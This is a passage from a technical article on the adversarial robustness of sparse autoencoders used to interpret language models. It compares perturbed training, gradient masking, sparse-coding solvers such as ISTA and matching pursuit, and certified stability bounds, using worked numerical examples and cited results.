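The Frobenius norm ‖W_A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W_A, so its square is the sum of the squared row lengths.

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. Suppose 32 latents are active and their encoder rows are perpendicular and of unit length. The matrix of these rows has a spectral norm of 1 and a squared Frobenius norm of 32. A perturbation of length ε then changes the latents by a squared distance of at most ε², which is 72 times the average over random directions, 32ε²/2,304 = ε²/72. Random noise would need to be about 8.5 times as long as the adversarial perturbation to cause the same squared change on average, and noise that large may change which latents are active or move the activation outside the realistic range.

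The gap grows when rows overlap. If all 32 rows pointed the same way, the squared spectral norm would be 32 and the ratio would be 2,304. The Frobenius norm would not change, because it depends only on the rows' lengths. On a fixed support, noise training is therefore another form of the Jacobian penalty and does not push the encoder to separate overlapping rows, whereas worst-case training does. In the toy JumpReLU encoder, the rows of active latents 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the worst squared change is 1.8ε² and the average is ε². Making the rows perpendicular would lower the worst case to ε² without affecting the average.

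Random changes can still be useful. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method raised accuracy under attack by 18.7 percentage points when it searched over 50 edits per caption, and by 9.9 points when it used one random edit instead. Random noise on activations would probably give less than about half the benefit of a search, because an attacker has far more options in 2,304 continuous dimensions than with character edits.

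### Masked regularization

The closest method to perturbed training for SAEs makes random changes to text. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before passing it to the language model. Masking a token also changes the activations of later tokens, because their context is different. The masking was meant to break up words and features that usually occur together, since these co-occurrences encourage absorption.

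The SAE encodes the activation of the masked text and reconstructs that same activation, with an otherwise standard loss. The loss doesn't use the activation of the unmasked text, so no term penalizes differences between the codes for the two versions.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, on 500 million tokens and at four sparsity levels. Each cell below gives the result without masking, then with masking. All scores are percentages, and a higher absorption score means less absorption.

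| | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, absorption score | 86.1 / 88.5 | 91.6 / 93.5 | 94.7 / 96.4 | 97.4 / 98.0 |
| Pythia, explained variance | 72.2 / 71.3 | 77.4 / 76.9 | 82.3 / 82.4 | 87.8 / 88.8 |
| Pythia, sparse probing | 73.5 / 75.6 | 75.1 / 77.1 | 78.7 / 77.7 | 79.6 / 79.6 |
| Gemma, absorption score | 90.8 / 94.6 | 97.4 / 98.8 | 99.0 / 97.3 | 99.2 / 99.0 |
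| Gemma, explained variance | 53.5 / 53.1 | 59.0 / 59.4 | 64.5 / 64.8 | 69.9 / 71.1 |
| Gemma, sparse probing | 74.5 / 74.2 | 73.3 / 77.3 | 74.7 / 74.2 | 75.7 / 75.4 |

They describe the improvement as consistent, but the results are more mixed. Masking helped in 24 of 40 comparisons and hurt in 16, counting two further tests that delete selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Absorption improved at every sparsity level for Pythia but got worse for Gemma at an L0 of 80 and 160. Gemma's probing scores fell at three of the four levels. Many of the differences are also small. Only one of the eight probing differences exceeds Chanin's threshold of about 3.5 points for single-latent probing.

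The clearest gain was in absorption at an L0 of 20, where both models improved. More masking increased this gain. For Pythia, increasing the masked share from 30% to 50% raised the absorption score from 88.5 to 89.6 but lowered explained variance from 71.3 to 69.5.

Masking also raised the average AUC of probes on the eight shifted datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used, by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations still did better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report this test only at an L0 of 20.

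They didn't attack the SAEs or count how many latents switch when a text changes. Less absorption should remove one cause of switching, but the margins around thresholds could be just as narrow.

### A case where the worst change has a formula

Robust sparse PCA shows what adversarial training does when nobody has to search for the worst change. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear autoencoder with a few latents, no threshold and perpendicular atoms of unit length. Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, let an adversary shift each latent j by up to ρⱼ before the decoder rebuilds the clean input. The worst squared error is then exactly

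‖h − DDᵀh‖² + Σⱼ (|wⱼ·h − dⱼ·h| + ρⱼ)²

The first term is the part of h that no combination of the atoms can represent. In the second term, |wⱼ·h − dⱼ·h| is the size of latent j's error on the clean input. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the latents' errors don't interact, so the adversary maximizes the reconstruction error by adding an error of size ρⱼ to each latent, with the same sign as its clean error.

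For example, if a latent is off by 0.10 and the adversary can add 0.08, the worst squared error is 0.18² = 0.0324. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 would give 0.10² + 0.08² = 0.0164 on average, because the noise moves the latent toward its correct value as often as away from it.

The formula also shows which features the encoder keeps. If the encoder row is a times the atom, the feature has strength f, and the shift per unit of row length is ρ, the error is |1 − a|f + aρ. This is smallest at a = 1 when f is greater than ρ, and at a = 0 when f is smaller. Training on random noise shrinks every feature a little, whereas training on worst-case perturbations leaves strong features intact and removes those that the adversary could cancel. The transition is less abrupt over a whole dataset, but Vävinggren and colleagues prove that the best encoder row is zero above a certain radius.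 An SAE trained at too large an ε would probably also lose latents.

Vävinggren and colleagues set ρⱼ to a multiple of the sum of the absolute entries of wⱼ. This is the furthest that latent j can move if the adversary may change every entry of the input by up to a fixed amount. This choice pushes many entries of wⱼ to zero, so "sparse" here means that each latent depends on few input variables, not that few latents are active. Their goal was sparsity, and they say explicitly that they were not trying to resist corrupted data. On a wheat dataset with 504 plant lines and 55,067 genetic markers, the method reconstructed unseen lines about as well as other versions of PCA while using fewer markers.

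Shifting a latent is equivalent to perturbing the input when there is only one latent, but when there are several, a single perturbation shifts them all together and usually can't be the worst one for each. The formula overstates the effect of the worst perturbation because it uses a separate one for each latent. For 32 latents with perpendicular unit-length encoder rows and no clean error, separate perturbations with a Euclidean radius of ε produce a total squared error of 32ε², while a single shared perturbation produces at most ε². The hinge penalty overstates the effect in the same way.

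The formula is not exact for an SAE, because atoms overlap and latents switch on and off. It could be an approximation when the input is far from any threshold and the active atoms are nearly perpendicular.

### How blocked gradients hide weaknesses

Without a formula for the worst-case perturbation, adversarial training depends on how well its attack can find damaging perturbations. JumpReLU and TopK make gradient-based attacks unreliable because a latent that is off has zero gradient, even if a small change to the input would turn it on.

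In the toy JumpReLU encoder, a gradient attack can miss the worst perturbation. At h = (0.90, 0.80), latents 1 and 2 are on, and latent 3 is off because its pre-activation of 0.80 is below its threshold of 0.85. With a radius of 0.08, following the gradient usually leads to δ = (0.076, 0.025) or its opposite, which changes the code by 0.11. The worst perturbation is (0, 0.08), which turns latent 3 on and changes the code by 0.88, eight times as much. In two dimensions, a few random restarts would probably find it, because about 13% of the allowed perturbations turn latent 3 on. In 2,304 dimensions, restarts rarely help, because a random perturbation of length ε typically changes the pre-activation of a latent with a unit-length encoder vector by only ε/48. Training would then reduce the harmless changes that the attack finds and leave the jump in place.

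Researchers call this gradient masking. The defense looks strong because its gradients don't help an attacker find the attacks that would succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) used the TopK rule in every layer of image classifiers to disrupt gradients. They proved that in a layer with random weights, the more units there are, the smaller the change needed to alter which units the rule keeps. This sensitivity helped their defense by hindering the attacker, but in an SAE a change in which units are kept is itself the failure.

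With adversarial training, a classifier that kept the top 10% of units in each layer correctly classified 50.7% of small photographs under the attacks tested, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. Without adversarial training, the figures were 13.1% and 0%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the released models again. As the image changed, the loss stayed roughly flat between sudden jumps, so the gradient at a single point gave little information about how to change the image. To smooth out the jumps, they averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary classifier and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had added almost no robustness, apparently because the jumps also hindered the attack used in training.

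The same doubt applies to the finding by Saiyed and colleagues that inserting an SAE makes a language model harder to attack. The median success rate of a gradient-based attack across six models fell from 55% to 19%. Gradients still pass through the SAE, which they argue rules out gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues' case shows that such gradients can still mislead. An attack that doesn't use gradients also did worse, with its success rate falling from 19% to 10%, which is better evidence. But the gradient-based attack may have stopped too early. For Llama 3.1 8B, running it for 1,500 steps instead of 500 raised the success rate of the resulting prompts on the unmodified model from 24% to 64%.

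Some common checks would miss the problem. Elimadi accepted an adversarially trained model only if a ten-step attack raised the loss by at most 0.10 nats more than a one-step attack, and two of the six candidates failed. The toy encoder could pass this check because both attacks could miss latent 3 and raise the loss by similar amounts.

An SAE allows a better check of attacks on activations because its encoder is linear up to the threshold. The margin formulas give the exact distance to the nearest point where a latent switches on or off. If that distance is less than ε and the attack switches no latents, the attack has failed. The formulas also give the perturbation it missed, which is along a latent's encoder row or, for TopK, along the difference between two rows.

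Text has no such formula, but an attacker can still get around the blocked gradients. Li and colleagues computed gradients from the pre-activations, which exist even for inactive latents, and used them to suggest replacement tokens. They then ranked these candidates by their effect on the actual top latents. When the target was a single latent, they ranked candidates by the target's position among all latents, since an on-or-off result wouldn't show whether the search was getting closer. An SAE trained on perturbed activations would still be exposed to this kind of search, because a single edited token may move the activation much further than ε.

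## Solving for the sparse code instead of predicting it

A one-pass encoder computes each latent's pre-activation regardless of whether another latent already accounts for the same part of the activation. Training on perturbed inputs can make that calculation less sensitive to perturbations, but features whose directions overlap with a latent's own still contribute to its pre-activation. The alternative is to drop the encoder, keep the dictionary, and search for the best sparse code for each activation. This approach, called sparse coding, is older than SAEs.

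### The problem for a fixed dictionary

Take a dictionary D with unit-length atoms, and subtract the decoder's offset from h. The solved code is the z that minimizes

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, with every zᵢ ≥ 0

This is nearly the same trade-off as in the SAE loss. SAE training adjusts the encoder's weights to do well on average over a dataset, whereas here an algorithm adjusts the code itself for one activation. The problem is convex, so a descent method won't get stuck in a poor solution.

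Another version drops the penalty and allows at most k nonzero latents. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, notes that this version is NP-hard, so practical algorithms only approximate its solution.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate that if a model represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear solver needs about 920 dimensions to identify the active ones, while linear detectors need about 20,000. They give 4,096 dimensions as typical for a language model's activations, which is enough for the solver but not for the detectors. These estimates are rough because they leave out constant factors.

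### Two overlapping atoms in a plane

Let the dictionary have two unit-length atoms 60° apart, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.50, 0.87), and let h equal d₁. The right code is then (1, 0).

A tied encoder, whose rows are the atoms themselves, gives the first latent a pre-activation of 1 and the second cos 60° = 0.5. TopK with k = 2 keeps both, so the second latent is falsely active and the reconstruction d₁ + 0.5d₂ misses h by 0.5. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the first latent and reconstructs h exactly. The mistake depends on k being larger than the number of features present, which is bound to happen on some tokens if k is fixed and the number of features varies.

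A threshold of 0.6 would also silence the second latent, but it would miss the second feature when that feature is present alone at a strength of 0.5, because the pre-activation is 0.5 in both cases. An untied encoder could solve this small example by computing the second latent along a direction perpendicular to d₁. With three atoms in the plane, though, a latent's encoder direction can't be perpendicular to both of the other atoms unless those two lie on the same line.

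### Iterative soft thresholding

The standard method for the convex problem starts from z = 0 and repeats one update:

z ← max(0, z + η Dᵀ(h − Dz) − ηλ)

Each update has three parts:

1. Compute the residual h − Dz, which is the part of the activation that the current code doesn't explain.
2. Raise or lower each latent according to how well its atom matches the residual. The step size η controls how far.
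3. Subtract ηλ from every latent and set any negative results to zero.

With η = 1, latent i's value before the penalty is

dᵢ·h − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ

The first term is what a tied encoder computes. The sum removes the part of that match that the other active latents already explain. In the plane example with λ = 0.1, the code develops as follows:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
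| Update 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Update 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Update 4 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Update 5 and later | 0.90 | 0 |

The first update is exactly a tied ReLU encoder with an offset of −0.1, and it falsely activates the second latent. In the second update, the first latent's activation of 0.90 accounts for 0.45 of the second latent's match of 0.5, and the L1 penalty removes the remaining 0.05. The first latent ends at 0.90 instead of 1 because the L1 penalty shrinks it, as it does in an SAE.

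FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that adds momentum. A similar method, iterative hard thresholding, keeps the k largest latents after every update instead of subtracting a penalty. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) builds it into an SAE, where the number of updates does not depend on k. An ordinary TopK encoder resembles a single such update.

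*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls this subtraction "explaining away" and illustrates it with a wet lawn, which could be caused by rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof isn't direct evidence about the sprinkler, but it makes rain more likely. Because rain would explain the wet lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely.

### Matching pursuit

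Matching pursuit does the subtraction one atom at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out like this:

1. Start with the residual r = h and an empty code.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with r.
3. Add that dot product to the atom's latent.
4. Subtract the atom's contribution from r, and repeat.

The algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps or when r is short enough. Each step leaves r perpendicular to the atom just chosen and never makes r longer.

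In the plane example, the dot products are 1 and 0.5, so matching pursuit picks the first atom. Subtracting it leaves a residual of zero. The second atom's dot product with zero is zero, so the algorithm stops with the code (1, 0), even if it is allowed two latents.

When both features are present, selecting each atom once may not be enough. Suppose h = d₁ + 0.5d₂. The first atom's dot product with h is 1.25, because it includes half of the second feature's strength. The second atom then gets only 0.375, so the code after two steps is (1.25, 0.375) instead of (1, 0.5). Orthogonal matching pursuit fixes this by recomputing all the chosen latents' values together after every selection, and it recovers the exact code here.

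### The amortization gap

A trained encoder spreads the work of inference over a whole dataset, so researchers call its predictions amortized. The amortization gap is how much worse the predicted code is than the best one. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap can't be zero for an ordinary encoder.

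The theorem assumes that an m-dimensional activation is a sum of at most k features from a larger set of n, where k is at least 2. It also assumes that the projection into m dimensions roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, which requires m to be at least about k log(n/k). Under these conditions, a solver can recover the features' strengths, up to sign, but an encoder that applies one matrix followed by a ReLU can't do so for every sparse input.

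The proof compares features alone and in pairs. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, latent 1 must have a pre-activation of 1 and every other latent must have zero or less. The same holds for feature 2 and latent 2. When both features are present, linearity makes latent 1's pre-activation equal to 1 plus feature 2's contribution. The total must still be 1, so that contribution must be zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that each feature may affect only its own latent, so the matrix that maps features to pre-activations has rank n. But the features reach the encoder through only m dimensions, so the matrix's rank is at most m. Since m is smaller than n, no such encoder exists.

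The theorem is a worst-case result about exact values, and it doesn't show that the gap is large or that the wrong latents become active. If all the features have strength 1 and the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions is below 1/(2k), a tied encoder with a threshold of 0.5 always finds the right support. Cross-talk still makes its values slightly wrong, which is enough to make the gap nonzero.

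Vafaii and colleagues prove a related limit on computing the probability that a feature is present. If a feature's atom overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection of h gives the exact probability for every input. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where each latent also depends on the others' pre-activations.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data made from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its latents and the true features. When every method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. It also scored higher for almost every combination of sizes they tried, though by less when some features were much more common than others.

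An encoder built as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a hidden layer, beat the SAE encoder by about 0.1 in correlation when trained directly on the true codes, and by slightly more with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. An encoder can therefore close some of the gap while still working in a single pass.

O'Neill and colleagues report that sparse coding needed about as much total computation as one of the MLPs. Their figure for sparse coding is probably too low, because their formula counts the multiplication by the dictionary once for a whole set of inputs, while their formula for the SAE counts it once per input.

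They then trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens and 16,896 latents. For sparse coding, they used the locally competitive algorithm, which is related to soft thresholding and makes active latents suppress their neighbors. They ran it for 100 steps per batch. GPT-4o described 500 latents from each method and predicted which texts would activate them.

| | ReLU SAE | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
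|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median interpretability score (F1) | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding used about half as many latents as the SAE, so its higher error doesn't show that it reconstructs worse. But its latents were no easier to interpret than the SAE's. The large improvement in interpretability came from the MLP, which predicts the code. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they tuned sparse coding poorly, and they say the MLP's lead needs more investigation. They also based each latent's description on its ten strongest examples, which shows little about weak activations.

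### Replacing the encoder after training

A developer who already has a trained SAE can keep its dictionary and solve for the codes with inference-time optimization, which needs no retraining. In synthetic experiments, O'Neill and colleagues found that inference-time optimization, when given the true dictionary, matched the true features better than any trained encoder, including the MLPs.

A real SAE's dictionary is unlikely to be that good. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much this matters on data generated from known features. They kept certain combinations of these features out of training and tested on them. The codes FISTA found with the true dictionary gave about 97% accuracy on a classification task, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 features. With an SAE's dictionary, FISTA recovered the features no better than the SAE's own encoder did, because many of the dictionary's atoms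 pointed in the wrong directions. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero didn't help.

Also solving for the code during training, so that the dictionary adapts to it, worked better on small problems. With 100 features, the match between learned and true features rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples, while more data didn't close the gap for SAEs. But with 10,000 features, the match fell to about 0.3.

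On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, classifiers trained on these solved codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for classifiers trained on a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% for those trained on the raw activations. These tests used ordinary text, so they don't show whether the advantage on new combinations of features carries over to language models.

Solving for the sparse code changes which inputs activate each latent, even when it improves reconstruction, so we would need to recheck the latents' labels and any monitor that uses the latents.

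### Matching-pursuit SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, June 2025) turns matching pursuit into an SAE. The algorithm replaces the encoder, each of its steps becomes a layer, and training updates the dictionary by backpropagating through all the steps. The motivation is that many concepts form hierarchies, in which related concepts overlap more than a one-pass encoder can handle.

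A test of this used 20 synthetic concepts arranged in a tree, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The children's directions were perpendicular to their parents' but overlapped with their siblings'. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child atoms that tilted toward the parent, which is a form of absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but made siblings point away from each other. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both relationships, but it also got worse when siblings overlapped strongly.

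It also explained more variance at the same sparsity on four image models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT). Its atoms overlapped more than those of other SAEs, but the atoms it chose for any one input overlapped less, as expected, since it subtracts each atom before choosing the next. Allowing more steps after training always improved reconstruction, whereas TopK SAEs can get worse when k changes.

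Results on language models are less encouraging. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025), matching-pursuit SAEs for Gemma 2 2B reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of 85 and 265. But they did worse at sparse probing, with 1 or 16 latents, and much worse on feature absorption.

A third atom in the plane example suggests why. If it lies halfway between the other two, at 30° from each, and h = d₁ + d₂, then it points along h. Matching pursuit picks it first, leaves no residual, and never activates latents 1 and 2. A tied encoder gives those two latents pre-activations of 1.5 each, so they can still become active. Subtraction prevents false activations, but it also keeps the latents for the parts inactive when the dictionary has an atom for their combination. The L1 penalty also favors the combined atom, as in the earlier absorption example.

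*SynthSAEBench* also found that SAEs can reconstruct better while learning worse features, in tests on data with 16,384 known features. As the features overlapped more, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. Matching pursuit is more flexible, and apparently it can use accidental overlaps to reconstruct activations without learning the features behind them. Ordinary SAEs also reconstruct better by blending features when their L0 is too low.

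But solving doesn't always produce worse latents. Vafaii and colleagues train a model called BeFOND, which has no encoder and uses ten rounds of explaining away to compute the probability that each latent is active. They also change how the dictionary learns, so that rare features don't learn more slowly than common ones. With 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND's best single latent classified texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same 50 million tokens. Each score varied by about 0.2 points between training seeds. On a test of editing one attribute of a concept while keeping the others the same, BeFOND scored 0.827 and the best one-pass SAE with the same training budget scored 0.748.

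A second iterative method that learned its dictionary conventionally scored only 75.1% and 0.685 on the same two tests. Repeated inference alone was therefore not enough, which fits the finding by Barin-Pacela and colleagues that the dictionary is the main bottleneck.

### Computation and tuning

Each step of matching pursuit compares the residual with every atom, which takes as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder. For Gemma 2 2B and 32,768 latents, that is about 75 million multiplications, so 85 steps take about 6.4 billion. The language model uses roughly 2.6 billion per token, so encoding one layer's activations this way would take more than twice as much computation as running the model.

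Soft thresholding also takes a lot of computation, for a similar reason. By O'Neill and colleagues' formulas, 100 updates on their GPT-2 dictionary take about 100 times as much computation as the SAE. Large dictionaries also need small updates. The method is only sure to converge if η is below 2/‖D‖², and ‖D‖² is at least the number of latents divided by the number of dimensions. For the GPT-2 dictionary that ratio is 22, so η has to be below 0.09.

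The steps must also run one after another, which makes poor use of GPUs. Chanin's ordinary SAEs took about 2 hours to train on 300 million tokens. Matching-pursuit SAEs could take over 100 hours without a cap on the number of steps, and the slower capped versions took around 24 hours. Running exactly 85 steps for every token was more than three times faster than letting the number vary, and reconstruction was slightly better. Two of the standard SAEBench evaluations were still too slow to be practical.

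There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- Storing the dot products between all pairs of atoms makes each matching-pursuit step a simple subtraction per latent. That takes about a billion numbers for 32,768 latents but 275 billion for 524,288.
- Mendoza-Smith gives each atom only a few nonzero entries, so that comparing it with the residual takes fewer multiplications. With 7 entries per atom, an SAE for Qwen2.5-3B stored 293 times fewer decoder values and kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered.
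- *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary from stored activations, adding those that matching pursuit reconstructs worst. This takes about 1% of the usual training time, generally with some loss of performance, but encoding still requires matching pursuit.

A solver also has settings that an encoder doesn't, and they affect which latents count as active. In the plane example, stopping soft thresholding after three updates would leave the second latent active at 0.05. In the GPT-2 experiment, none of the sparse coding latents was exactly zero after 100 steps, so O'Neill and colleagues counted only values above 0.00001. Both the L0 of 18.6 and the support depend on that cutoff.

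### A more accurate code can be less stable

None of these experiments perturbs an activation and counts how many latents switch. The tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues on new combinations of features come closest, but they change the data rather than mount an attack. Better reconstruction or a closer match to the true features doesn't show that the code is stable, because these measure the code's accuracy at h, not how much it changes between h and h + δ.

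The plane example shows that a correct code can still be easy to change. With λ = 0.1, the solved code for h = d₁ correctly leaves the second latent off, but a push of only 0.06 perpendicular to the first atom is enough to start turning it on. Matching pursuit with two steps has no margin here, since almost any push leaves a small residual for the second atom to match. Only a rule that ignores short residuals would prevent this.

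Matching pursuit can also jump when two atoms tie. Suppose the two atoms have length 1 and are 60° apart, and h has length 1 and points almost halfway between them. Two steps give the code (0.87, 0.43) if h is slightly closer to the first atom and (0.43, 0.87) if it is slightly closer to the second, so an arbitrarily small push can move the code by 0.61. A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 gives (0.87, 0.87) on both sides of the tie, so it doesn't jump, but its reconstruction error is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for matching pursuit. In a large dictionary, the first choice also affects every later one, so a single tie could change much of the support.

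Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this particular jump because after two steps it gives both latents the value 0.58. The convex problem also avoids it, since its solution changes continuously with h for these two atoms. Neither method is stable in general when the dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions. Stability guarantees then depend on how much the atoms overlap and how many are active.

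## When a solved sparse code is stable

The best sparse code for h + δ can differ greatly from the best code for h if some of the dictionary's atoms nearly cancel each other, because the optimizer can exchange one atom for another with almost no increase in the loss.

### Two atoms five degrees apart

Let d₁ and d₂ be unit-length atoms 5° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.996, and let h = 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂. With λ = 0.1, the solved code is (0.45, 0.45), but the objective at (0.90, 0) is less than 1% higher. Adding 0.45(d₁ − d₂) to h makes (0.90, 0) the best code. This perturbation has a length of only 0.04 because the two atoms nearly cancel, yet it turns latent 2 off and moves the code by 0.64. The opposite perturbation turns latent 1 off.

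Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, derives the general rule. While both latents stay active, a push along d₁ − d₂ moves the code by 1/√(1 − c) times the length of the push, where c is the atoms' cosine similarity. For atoms 5° apart, that factor is 16. For a tied ReLU encoder, the factor is only √(1 − c), or 0.06, but the encoder also gives both latents a pre-activation of about 1, so it reconstructs h at roughly twice its proper length. The solved code is accurate because it separates similar atoms, which also makes it sensitive to the push.

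Three or more atoms can cancel even if no two of them are close. For any set of active atoms, the largest factor is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of those atoms. This singular value is the least that the matrix scales any vector. Seung trained a dictionary of 784 atoms on MNIST digits and solved for the codes almost exactly. The first digit had 122 active atoms. The closest two had a cosine similarity of about 0.6, which alone would give a factor of 1.6, but the whole set had a factor of 6.3.

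Across 4,000 samples, the codes changed most when a digit was slightly warped, less when another image was blended in, and least when random noise was added. Most random noise points in directions that the active atoms don't cover, so a test with noise would make these codes look stable. The warps don't change which digit an image shows, but they change the code so much that a nearest-neighbor classifier did worse on the codes than on the raw pixels.

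### The encoder gap

A solved code also shows which inactive latents are close to turning on. At the solution, the residual r = h − Dz satisfies dᵢ·r = λ for every active latent i and dᵢ·r ≤ λ for every inactive one, where dᵢ is the latent's atom. The smaller the difference λ − dᵢ·r, the closer an inactive latent is to turning on.

Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, turn this into a single number for each input, now usually called the encoder gap:

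τₛ = the (s + 1)th smallest value of λ − |dᵢ·r| over all atoms

The absolute value is needed because the latents can be negative. If exactly s latents are active, they fill the first s places with zeros, and τₛ is the value for the inactive atom closest to becoming active. A larger s skips the closest few inactive atoms, so that a single atom about to become active doesn't reduce the whole measure to zero.

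For h = d₁ and λ = 0.1, the residual is 0.1d₁, and τ₁ is 0.1(1 − c). τ₁ is therefore 0.05 if the second atom is 60° from d₁ and 0.0004 if it is 5° away.

Mehta and Gray used the gap to show that a small change to the dictionary barely changes the code. A geometric argument extends this result to changes in the input. The residual is the closest point to h among all vectors whose dot product with every atom is at most λ. Those vectors form a convex set, so moving h by ε moves the residual by at most ε. Because the atoms have unit length, their dot products with the residual also change by at most ε, so an atom with a gap larger than ε can't become active.

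By the same geometry, solving for the code exactly guarantees that the reconstruction Dz also moves by at most ε, however much the atoms overlap. The code can therefore change a lot only if D maps the change to almost nothing, as in the 5° example.

A gap doesn't stop active latents from turning off. To prove that the support stays identical, Mehta and Gray also require every active latent to exceed a minimum value.

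### A bound on the code and a certificate

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, combine the gap with a second condition, incoherence, meaning that no small group of atoms nearly cancels. They measure it with the restricted isometry constant ηₛ, the smallest number for which

(1 − ηₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + ηₛ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero latents. It is zero if the atoms are perpendicular, and it reaches 1 or more if some group of s atoms cancels completely. If τₛ is greater than 2ε and ηₛ is below 1, then for every δ of length ε or less,

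‖z(h + δ) − z(h)‖ ≤ ε/√(1 − ηₛ)

The bound follows from the geometry above. The gap restricts both codes to the same s atoms, the reconstruction moves by at most ε, and multiplying by D leaves the difference between the two codes with at least √(1 − ηₛ) times its original length. This argument only needs a gap greater than ε, so the factor of 2 in the published condition looks conservative.

The result means the values are stable. A latent whose value exceeds the bound can't turn off, but weaker ones can, and any inactive latents among the s atoms can turn on.

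Sulam and colleagues put a linear classifier on top of the code and derive a certificate for its output. The predicted class can't change as long as

ε ≤ min( τₛ/2, √(1 − ηₛ) · a/c )

Here a is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. With a gap of 0.1, a lead of 0.2, c = 1 and ηₛ = 0.36, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.16, so the certificate covers pushes up to 0.05. Computing ηₛ exactly is impractical for most dictionaries, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper limit, the largest total overlap between one atom and any s − 1 others. That total is at most (s − 1)μ, where the coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms.

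They also prove a generalization theorem. If the smallest gap on the training examples, τₛ, exceeds 2ε and there are enough examples, the classifier's average loss under attack is similar on the training data and on new data. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(τₛ − 2ε)², so a gap barely above 2ε requires a very large training set.

On synthetic data with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, attacks within the certified radius never changed a label. On 200 MNIST test digits, the classifier correctly classified and certified a share of images comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. Sulam and colleagues report these shares only in plots. Their certificate takes far less computation and holds with certainty, whereas smoothing's holds with high probability. But the MNIST dictionary had only 256 atoms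 for images of 784 pixels, and training penalized overlap between atoms. With fewer atoms than dimensions, all the atoms can be perpendicular, which is impossible in an ordinary SAE because it has more atoms than dimensions.

An older kind of theorem more directly addresses which latents are active. *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit* (Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version that also allows latents to be penalized in groups. Suppose h is exactly a sum of k atoms, k is at most ⅓(1 + 1/μ), and λ is three times the length of the perturbation. Then no latent outside the true k turns on, and each value is within 6ε of the true one, so every latent larger than 6ε stays on.

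### What a larger penalty costs

The simplest way to enlarge the gap is to raise λ. The gap cannot exceed λ, so the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2. In the example with atoms 60° apart, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the gap from 0.05 to 0.15 but lowers the active latent from 0.90 to 0.70. Similarly, when Sulam and colleagues raised λ from 0.2 to 0.3 on MNIST, the change allowed larger certified radii but made the codes simpler, which hurts the classifier's accuracy.

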